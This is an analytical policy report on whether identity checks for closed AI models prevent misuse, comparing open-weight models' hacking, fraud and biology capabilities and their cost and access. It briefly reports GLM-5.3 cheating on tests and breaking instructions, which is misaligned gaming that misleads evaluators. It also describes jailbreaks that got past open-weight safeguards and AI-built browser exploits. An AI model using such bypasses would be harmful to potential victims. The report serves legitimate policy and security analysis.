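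A more important limit is that all the closed models GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched were older than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two models brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. The July figures show open-weight models catching up with the level before those jumps. AISI warns that the figures don't predict whether later open-weight models will make similar jumps.

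Kimi K3, which came out later in July, was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leaders. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole network in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

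ExploitBench showed a wider gap. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with an average of 76% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious stage is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The top models reached it on an average of 20 flaws, and K3 never did. The joint assessment was preliminary, used few benchmarks and did not convert the gap into months. Even so, Raschka's general lag of 95 days for K3 would be a poor guide to what an attacker loses by switching to it.

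GLM-5.3 followed in August and narrowed the gap. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke instructions in separate tests, which is a reason to check how it earned its scores elsewhere.

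The most recent estimate of the lag in months comes from Epoch's hacking index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this does not show that the lag grew after July. About six months seems a reasonable working figure for hacking in late 2026, with a wide margin either way.

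The newest open-weight leader, K3.1 Pro, may not change that figure, because Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). An attacker might therefore do better with GLM-5.3, even though K3.1 Pro has the shortest general lag. The reduction may not last, since anyone with the weights can train the model further.

### Which closed model to compare with

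The right comparison for assessing an identity check is between open-weight models and the closed model an unverified user could reach if there were no check. That closed model should have its safeguards on, because C is defined to count only the harm left after safeguards.

The size of the gap depends on which closed model is used for comparison. In CAISI's scores, GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but only 19 behind GPT-5.5, which was publicly available. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders of important software, so dropping an ordinary identity check would not have let anyone else use it.

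Whether to compare open-weight models with gated ones depends on which identity check a company is evaluating. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company deciding whether to verify ordinary customers should leave those models out of the comparison, but one deciding whether to keep the registration requirement should compare open-weight models with them, because dropping the requirement would let unregistered organisations use them for exploits.

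Measuring the lag from public release leaves out unreleased models, and closed developers often hold a finished model for months. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay at 218 days for GPT-4, and at 114 days between Mythos and the release of Fable if Mythos finished training in mid-February. Counting from the end of training would therefore lengthen the lag considerably. The longer figure is useful for predicting what the next public model will be able to do, but it includes time when customers had no access to the model and so couldn't misuse it.

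It is harder to adjust the gap for safeguards. In its ability tests, CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, and these were also off in the joint test of Kimi K3. That is sensible for measuring ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the filters on. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them. Both choices can make the gap look wider than it is for a misuser choosing between an ordinary account and a download. The scores are a better guide to gated access, where approved users face fewer refusals.

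The correction could be large. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten attack-building tasks, the model never refused, though it refused most openly malicious requests. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this finding, but the result is consistent with what CAISI found for GLM-5.2.

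For some attacks, then, an ordinary Claude account may be less useful to an attacker than a downloaded GLM-5.3, even if the Claude model is more capable. Where that is true, O exceeds C, and turning people away can increase harm. An attacker who can pass the work off as legitimate security testing gets more out of the closed model, so the lag measured with safeguards off is more accurate for them.

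How far open-weight models trail also depends on the closed developer. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index even before its weights were released. By that measure, an identity check on Astra protects no lead in general ability, while Raschka's figures suggest that a check on the best Claude model protects a lead of about three months. Astra probably does lead in hacking, because OpenAI rates it as highly capable there and Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

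A blocked user's best alternative may be another closed model, because OpenAI lets unapproved customers keep the access they already had. If that access includes a closed model three months behind the newest one, and the best open-weight model is six months behind, the user will do better with the older closed model unless safeguards interfere. An identity check on only the newest model then withholds three months of progress from the user rather than six.

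## Which kinds of misuse need the best model

A six-month lag hinders a blocked misuser a great deal in some crimes and hardly at all in others. Some crimes require only a fixed level of ability, so any model that reaches it will do and a better one adds little. In others, the attacker has to beat a defender who may also be using AI, so the ability needed keeps rising.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best closed and open-weight models each gain one point of ability a month and that the open-weight model stays six points behind. A crime that requires 60 points becomes possible with the closed model in January and with the open-weight model in July. During those six months, an identity check on the closed model can keep the ability from the people it turns away. From July onwards, the capability gap, C − O, is roughly zero for that crime, however far ahead the closed model later gets.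 In a contest against a defender who uses the best closed model, however, someone confined to open-weight models remains six points behind for as long as the lag lasts.

The same lag is therefore a one-time delay in the first case and a lasting handicap in the second. But it handicaps attackers only if defenders use the better model, so whether breaking into computers is a threshold crime or a contest can depend on the victim. If a company leaves old software running for years, attackers need only enough ability to exploit that software.

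When several models are good enough for a task, a misuser may choose between them on price. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less. A misuser with easy tasks may therefore prefer an open-weight model even when no API requires an identity check.

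### Fraud and phishing

Ordinary phishing, which uses messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, looks like a threshold crime. The message has to be fluent, plausible and suited to its recipient. GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated about level with GPT-5.2 overall, should be able to write business email well enough for that once someone has removed its refusals. This is an inference from what the task demands, not a count of victims. A proper test would send volunteers matched messages written by an open-weight model and a closed one, and compare how many people fell for each.

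For some fraud, a better model may help the criminal get past filters that banks and email providers keep changing, or sustain a long conversation with a wary victim. The criminal still needs accounts to send from and somewhere to receive the money, which a better model does not supply.

If O equals C for phishing, the check in the earlier example averts 112 units of harm instead of 336. The true figure is probably lower, because scammers were already effective before language models existed. If each scammer can do 8 units of harm without a model, rather than 2, the check averts only 28.

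### Finding and exploiting software flaws

To attack software, someone has to find suspicious code in a large program, recognise the flaw, confirm that it is real, and build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Each step has its own minimum level of model capability. People often disagree about whether open-weight models match Mythos Preview because they are relying on tests of different steps.

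Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE runs its own AI system for finding flaws, responded in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by testing small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. He gave eight of them the code containing one of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted, a 17-year-old mistake in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found it, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Results varied widely on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another system, OpenBSD. One open-weight model worked out the whole problem, while another classified the code as robust.

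The models had a lot of help. Fort gave each one the single function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, so they didn't have to search the rest of the operating system. He also explained how outside data reached the function and asked for a security assessment, which each model gave in one reply, without tools. Fort says the test doesn't show that open-weight models can find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. He argues that a well-designed harness can narrow the search, so the system around the model matters more than the model.

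Fort then checked another problem that a reader had raised by running six models three times each on the corrected FreeBSD code. They still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, so their reports of a flaw in the faulty code are weaker evidence that they can tell it from safe code.

Tests without hints came out differently. In the online discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, a critic of Fort's test cites an experiment by the security company Semgrep in which even leading models missed the flaws when they weren't told where to look. The critic adds that AISLE's own follow-up with small models rediscovered only the simpler FreeBSD flaw. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes another replication, in which Vidoc Security ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode, a freely available harness. Both models are closed,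 so the results are not evidence about open-weight models.

Fort's test supports only the fairly narrow claim that a leading model is no longer needed to spot some serious flaws in the right few lines of code. The test is also old. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, released in August, specifically to find flaws by having it practise. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests the harder step of building attacks. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

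### The Firefox study

The best evidence that an open-weight model can complete a serious attack comes from an Epoch AI study of the Firefox web browser. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, publishes security fixes in its source code before it releases the version that contains them. During this interval, known as the patch gap, an attacker can use the fix to work out what is wrong with the version people are still using. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) asked whether GLM-5.3 could do that by itself.

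The model received a version of Firefox and only the information that was public when that version came out. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the model had a few simple tools and one opening instruction, to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release. It worked without help for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

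GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Mozilla now ships updates every week, so an attacker this fast could have several days to use an exploit before the fix arrives.

The $1,000 figure leaves out most of the project's cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. That budget fits poorly with their aim of imitating an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. A real attacker might need much less, since some of the money went on research rather than the attack. The first successful exploit would still cost well over $1,000, but later ones would be cheap.

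The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw, separate from those in the published fixes, to get past Firefox's normal protections. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Future attacks of this kind should therefore be harder, at least until someone finds another flaw that serves the same purpose.

Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failure does show that the threshold depends on the target. In October, an attacker could go after Firefox users without a closed model, but might still have gained a lot from a better model when attacking Chrome.

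Ament and colleagues presented the attack as a security exercise and met no refusals or blocks from any provider of GLM-5.3, including Z.ai. Hosted access to an open-weight model was therefore enough for this attack, even though a host could in principle have observed it.

### Breaking into networks

Breaking into an organisation's network takes a long chain of steps, and a watchful victim may notice any of them. The strongest closed models have a clear lead at this. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network AISI had built. The 32-step network in AISI's earlier tests was weakly defended and had a planted way in, whereas Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberate route for a model to find.

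Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that automated controls were running but no security team was watching for intruders, and that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. The test therefore shows that the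 models can defeat fixed defences, but how they would do against people who respond is still unknown.

AISI tested no open-weight model on Zero Energy, although it expects to test other developers' models later. GLM-5.3 would probably have failed, because it did worse at building exploits on ExploitBench than GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July and failed every attempt at Zero Energy. AISI says more time or different instructions might have helped Sol. The comparison is also weak evidence about GLM-5.3, because a network attack takes planning and persistence, which ExploitBench hardly tests.

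Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on the easier network, which suggests that open-weight models are nearly good enough to use against badly protected victims, though probably still far from good enough against hardened ones. Losing access to the best closed model would therefore hinder a spy who needs to get into one particular laboratory far more than an attacker who only wants money and can choose easy victims.

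That loss matters mainly for gated access, which OpenAI provides for GPT-6.2 Astra through a programme called Daybreak. The Zero Energy result is a reason to check carefully who gets into Daybreak, but a much weaker reason to require a passport from every customer of the ordinary model.

### Whether the lag gives defenders time to prepare

Even a short lag may be valuable if defenders use it well. They get the best closed models first and can find and repair the flaws those models can exploit before open-weight models catch up. AISI calls this preparation time. Anthropic gave the same reason for restricting Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers under Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. It expected defenders to benefit most in the long run, but warned that attackers might benefit first if AI developers released such models carelessly.

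Glasswing gave defenders a lead of a little under five months, counting to GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues treat as the point at which malicious actors got similarly capable models. They say Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Epoch's hacking index, however, puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models older than Mythos Preview, so by that measure defenders kept some of their lead.

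Mozilla used the time to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains why this might permanently shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders can't search everything. If machines can find nearly all the flaws that people can, and defenders run the machines first, attackers may run out of flaws to exploit.

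GLM-5.3 then broke six versions of Firefox in a row. The attacks started from flaws Mozilla had already found and was about to repair, so they don't refute its argument. But they show that the head start has a weakness, because every published repair can lead an attacker to a flaw that users still have. A programme that produces hundreds of repairs can therefore help attackers too, and finding flaws early helps only if users get the fixes quickly.

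Firefox is also close to the best case for defenders because it downloads updates by itself and needs only a restart, according to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study of attacks on flaws that already have a fix. Even so, some users are slow to update. Mozilla says in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that it normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, partly to protect them.

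Other organisations have to test a fix, get approval and schedule the work. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites a researcher at the security firm Dream, who said an attacker had built an exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and used it against government customers. Most organisations would not have met to approve a fix by then. The article also reports that experts expect defenders to see gains from AI two to three years after attackers automate their work.

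Some vulnerable systems will never be repaired. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes many old programs and connected devices that have no security team, including some that nobody can patch. Owners of the unpatchable ones would have to replace them or disconnect them from the internet, and few will do that within six months.

So the preparation argument is strong for widely used software with an active maintainer and automatic updates, and weak for neglected systems. Six months is enough to remove many of the flaws that would do the most damage. Defenders also have to become permanently faster, because they will have to do this again after the next jump in ability. They can keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend, and shorten the time between approval and installation.

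The argument also depends on some form of identity check. A developer can give defenders a head start only if it can tell them apart from everyone else who wants the same model. The check has to work only until open-weight models reach the same level, and it does the most good when defenders with access are using that time.

### Biology

Biological weapons may require a highly capable model, and defences against them may be very slow. General science scores are little help in judging whether open-weight models are already capable enough, because answering science questions is very different from carrying out delicate laboratory work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the leading closed models' 90.9% to 95.5%. On FrontierScience, a harder test drawn from science olympiads, it scored 74.5%, against 79% to 83% for the closed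 models.

The difference in safeguards is clearer. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, and a detailed wrong answer might even hold a novice back. Still, the result means that for a misuser with an ordinary account, the closed model's greater knowledge may matter less than its more frequent refusals.

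The most direct evidence on the threshold would come from trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with a model and some with only the internet. To be useful here, a trial would need to include an open-weight model with its refusals removed. It would then measure O − Z, the harm the open-weight model adds to what people could do anyway, which can't be learned from comparing two models' exam scores.

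In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued for treating biology differently from software. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question because it sells closed models, but Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and presents the imbalance between attack and defence as a worry that testing should settle.

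If Amodei is right, the preparation argument mostly fails for biology. A software company can ship a repair to millions of machines in a week, but a government that learned in January what open-weight models would be able to do in July could not have a vaccine ready for every plausible virus by then. It could start on measures that work against many diseases, such as stockpiling protective equipment and watching for outbreaks, but these would take much longer than six months.

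A delay can be worthwhile even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Suppose, for illustration, that a model available to everyone would create a 1% chance each year of a catastrophic attack. Keeping that ability from misusers for six months would avoid roughly half a percentage point of risk, which is a large benefit if the attack could kill millions of people. This protection ends when somebody publishes weights with the same ability.

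The value of an identity check on closed models therefore depends on what open-weight developers decide to release. Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and mentions research on training methods that might make open weights safer. Testing before release matters more for biology than for most software. If a test finds a dangerous ability after the weights are out, a browser maker can still repair the browser, but people's vulnerability to a pathogen can't be repaired in the same way.

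## What it takes to run an open-weight model without being identified

Someone refused access to a closed model can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, on rented hardware, or through an account with a company that hosts it. Only the first option requires no account at all. Few people own hardware that can run the best open-weight models, so a misuser usually has to choose between a weaker model that nobody can monitor and a stronger one that leaves some trace with a company.

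### How much memory the weights take up

A model answers at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory, close to the processors that do the arithmetic. Large models run on accelerators, chips built for this work, each with a fixed amount of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives their format as MXFP4, which stores a parameter in 4 bits. A byte is 8 bits, so:

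2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill ten H200s and leave almost nothing for working memory.

The released files are larger than this, partly because Moonshot did not compress everything. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists several parts that stay in a bulkier format, including the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, and the part that processes images. Lambda, a company that rents out accelerators, puts the files at about 1.56 terabytes, which raises the minimum to twelve H200s.

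In practice the model needs even more hardware, because it also needs memory for the text it is processing. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a free program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's newer B300 accelerators or at least sixteen B200s. Eight B200s have 1,440 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough for the calculated size but not for the actual files. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, but that advice is probably meant for a business with many customers, and one misuser needs far fewer.

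### Models that fit on a home computer

Smaller models need much less. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and fits comfortably in the 32 gigabytes of an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top graphics card for gamers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that run on one such card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that any new ability would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

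Later models roughly fit that pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, eight months after GPT-5's release. Its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, came out in August. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that it was only one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 about equal to a closed model from December 2025, so by this measure the home model was eight or nine months behind closed models.

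The gap is wider on harder work. LM Studio lists Alibaba's own score for Qwen3.8 27B on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, as 42.2. Moonshot's comparison for Kimi K3 on the same benchmark gives 46.2 for GLM-5.2, 67.0 for GPT-5.5 and 67.5 for K3. The developers used different harnesses, which could explain a difference of a few points, but probably not the 25 points between Qwen and GPT-5.5, a closed model from April. A model running on a home computer can therefore probably write a convincing phishing message, but it is a poor substitute for the best models in a long attack on a network.

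The hardware has also become more expensive. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, but by mid-2026 the lowest US listing was $3,899, according to Digital Citizen's *GPU Prices Remain Under Pressure* (2026). The Next Web found one version of the card at $4,982. Some people already own a suitable machine, though. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that runs at a usable speed on a top MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best model scored 10 on one index in May 2024 and 33 in October 2025. Those scores are for the full-precision versions that companies host, and the compressed copies that run on a laptop may do somewhat worse.

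Running an open-weight model locally takes little skill. Anyone who can install LM Studio, a desktop app for running models, can use Qwen3.8 27B without writing code. The shop that sold the computer and the website that supplied the weights may have some information about the user, but neither receives the user's prompts. The model's trained refusals are not much of an obstacle either, since users can often remove them.

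Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few users to run Kimi K3 on their own equipment because of the computing cost. A year's continuous rental of the eight B300s that vLLM recommends would cost about $630,000 at the price the rental company Runpod charges.

### Renting the hardware

A misuser can rent accelerators by the hour instead of for a year. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists hourly prices as of November 2026, and the table uses them to calculate the cost of running three models. The last column gives the cost for 48 hours, the most time Ament and colleagues allowed GLM-5.3 for each attack on Firefox.

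| Model and hardware | Total memory | Cost per hour | Cost of 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B on one RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1.39 | $67 |
| GLM-5.2, compressed to 4 bits, on four H200s | 564 GB | $21 | $1,016 |
| Kimi K3 on eight B300s | 2,304 GB | $72 | $3,452 |
| Kimi K3 on a cluster of sixteen B200s | 2,880 GB | $153 | $7,365 |

Running Kimi K3 for two days can cost less than buying the cheapest new RTX 5090. That cost is an obstacle for a bored teenager, but not for a gang that expects to steal a hundred times as much.

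Runpod's prices for single accelerators are close to the November medians in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which were $9.32 an hour for a B300 and $7.99 for a B200. Prices vary a lot between companies, and an H200 cost anywhere from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour. Finding the newest chips may be harder than paying for them, since only 10% of B300 listings and 15% of B200 listings showed confirmed availability. Older chips also work. Hyperstack, another rental company, ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, for $64 an hour.

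Renting hardware is nevertheless more expensive than paying for the developer's API. Lambda ran K3 on sixteen B200s with 32 simultaneous requests and processed 1,492 tokens a second, four-fifths of them input. At that speed, 100 million tokens take 18.6 hours, which would cost about $2,860 at Runpod's cluster price. Moonshot's own API charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the same work would cost $540, or less if the requests repeated earlier text. A lone misuser would probably pay more per token than Lambda's speed implies, because hardware of this size is efficient only when it serves many requests at once.

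Renting also takes more skill than installing an app. Following Lambda's instructions requires two linked servers, cluster-management software, nearly two terabytes of shared storage, and someone who can adapt the settings to their own network. Leaving out certain settings freezes the system. Setup is much simpler on a single server with eight B300s, because vLLM supplies a ready-made package and the command to start it. An experienced system administrator could handle either setup, but many people who commit fraud would need help even with the simpler one.

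Whether the user can be identified depends on the rental company. Lambda requires customers to create an account before they can launch anything. A company that takes card payments gets a name or at least a card number, and it can record the network addresses from which the customer connects. It does not ordinarily get a log of prompts, because the customer runs the model. Investigators could then learn that someone rented eight accelerators for a weekend without learning why. A rule requiring rental companies to identify their customers, like the one Egan and Heim proposed, would help only if it covered rentals this small.

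### Hosted open-weight models

The easiest way to use a large open-weight model is to let another company run it. On 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison (2026) reported that seven hosts were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model hosts, and that most of them charged the same as Moonshot. Cloudflare, better known for protecting websites, hosts GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists ten hosts for that model.

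These services need no more skill than a closed model's API, and often less money. AISI worked out the cost of one run of its simulated network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens:

| Model | Approximate cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

These sums are far below the $540 calculated for K3, probably because a model on a long task rereads much of the same text, and hosts charge less for repeated input. For K3, repeated input is a tenth of the normal price. Like AISI's costs per task, the sums are based on advertised prices. The cheapest run was V4-Pro's, which also got less far into the network than the other models' runs.

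For most misusers, price is a reason to switch to an open-weight model, though the savings vary. Kimi K3 costs less than a third as much per token as GPT-6 Astra. The investor Tunguz (2026) compared prices in July and found that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. A model with a low price per token can also be expensive to use if it needs many tokens. Qwen3.8 27B costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, but Artificial Analysis found that it was wordy and slow, and that an average task on its index cost $3.53.

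Hosted access leaves a record with the host. If the customer goes through a router, that record may identify only the router, and tracing the customer then requires both companies to cooperate.

The published terms for Kimi K3 deal mostly with commercial matters, and none of the clauses below ties an account to a real person. Databricks, a data company that hosts Moonshot AI's models, forbids customers to use the models or their output to build competing products, and forbids removing copyright and licence notices. Customers are responsible for following these terms. Moonshot's licence requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates exceeds $20 million in any twelve months.

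The licence could still matter for identity checks, because Moonshot could refuse to sign an agreement with a large host that doesn't verify its customers. But the clause is evidently meant to bring in money, and Moonshot has been seeking revenue-sharing deals with big American cloud companies. Hosts below the threshold don't need an agreement.

### What is left of the convenience argument

For most people stopped by an identity check, the real alternative to a closed model is a hosted open-weight model, which is about as easy to use and usually cheaper. Hosted access was enough for Ament and colleagues' attacks on Firefox. Defenders of identity checks often point out that closed models are easier to use than open-weight ones. They are right if the alternative is running Kimi K3 on rented servers, and many people would give up rather than do that, but inconvenience is much less of a deterrent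 when hosted models are available.

The same fact also weakens the critics' objection that a blocked misuser will move to a place where no AI company keeps logs. The easy route is to use another company's servers, where logs may exist and where a government could in principle require identity checks too. To escape all logging of prompts, the misuser must either accept the weaker models that fit on a home machine or find the money and skill to rent hardware. How much information investigators lose when a misuser changes hosts depends on whether the new host keeps useful records and looks at them.

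### How many people would switch

Nobody has published a measurement of how many people switch to an open-weight model after being turned away from a closed one. The nearest evidence comes from criminologists, who have long studied whether offenders go elsewhere when someone locks a door, lights a car park or puts more police on a street. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures. They found that displacement was the exception, and that when it occurred it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime from the measure.

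The POP Center, which publishes guides for police, reports that the evaluations contained 572 examinations of whether crime had moved or changed. Of these, 26% found displacement, while 27% found that crime also fell where nobody had intervened, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Only 49 examinations looked at whether offenders changed their methods, the closest match to changing models, and 22% of those found that they did.

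The 26% is the share of examinations that found any displacement, not the share of offenders who moved, so it isn't an estimate of s, the share of blocked misusers who switch. In any one of those examinations, nearly every offender might have moved, or only a few. The studies may also have missed some displacement, since offenders can move to places where nobody collects data or take up crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud, the POP Center's example.

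The reasons offenders do or don't move apply here better than the percentages do. According to the POP Center, displacement depends on how motivated the offender is and how familiar and close the alternative is. Career criminals and people who need money tend to look for another opportunity, while opportunists tend to stop. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel across town to steal because the local supermarket has improved its security.

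Someone misusing a model through an API can switch to another without travelling, risking being seen in an unfamiliar place or learning new skills. Moonshot's API accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a program written for one of their models needs few changes to work with K3. Lambda shows customers how to run K3 inside Claude Code, so a misuser can keep a familiar harness and replace only the model.

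A more basic difference is that most of the measures in the criminology studies protected the place or thing the offender was after, while an identity check takes away one tool and leaves the victims as exposed as before. A fraudster who loses access to Claude, for example, still has the same list of email addresses.

Some people will still give up. Many users of chat apps have never heard of Kimi or OpenRouter, and someone acting on a passing impulse may lose interest when asked for a passport. A check may even produce an online version of diffusion of benefits, by discouraging people from trying other services if they wrongly assume that all of them require the same documents.

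For people who already use an API, it seems reasonable to put s between 0.8 and 0.95. For people who know only a chat app, 0.5 is as good a guess as any. The choice of s affects only the part of the check's value that comes from convenience, which is the smaller part. In the earlier example, where 80% of blocked misusers switched, convenience accounted for 56 of the 336 units of harm averted. It would account for 14 if 95% switched and 140 if half did, while the 280 units from the capability gap would stay the same.

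Better numbers would have to come from the AI companies. OpenAI or Anthropic could count how many accounts already under suspicion abandon verification when asked for an identity document, but neither can see where those people go next. To find out, they would need to compare records with the hosts of open-weight models, for instance by checking whether the same fraud campaign or malicious code turned up there a week later.

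## Which models attackers have been found using

In 2026, security researchers described five hacking campaigns whose operators had left settings, logs and AI conversations on servers open to the internet. In most of these campaigns, the attackers did central parts of the work with models from Chinese developers that publish weights. None of the published findings shows an attacker running a large model on their own hardware, and several of the attackers also made an effort to get access to closed American models.

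### Why the name of the tool doesn't identify the model

News reports often say that an attacker "used Claude Code", but the attacker may not have used a Claude model, because Claude Code is a harness that can drive different models. It sends the user's instructions and a list of available tools to a model at an address in its settings. The model returns text or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. Claude Code carries out the request on the user's machine, sends back the result, and repeats the cycle until the task is done. The address is normally Anthropic's, but a user can replace it with that of DeepSeek, a host of GLM-5.3, or a reseller.

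A Claude Code log on an attacker's server therefore proves only that someone ran Claude Code. An investigator also needs the settings to find out which model answered, and even those may not identify it if the requests went through an intermediary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their account credentials. Only the company whose servers ran the model can say for certain which one it was.

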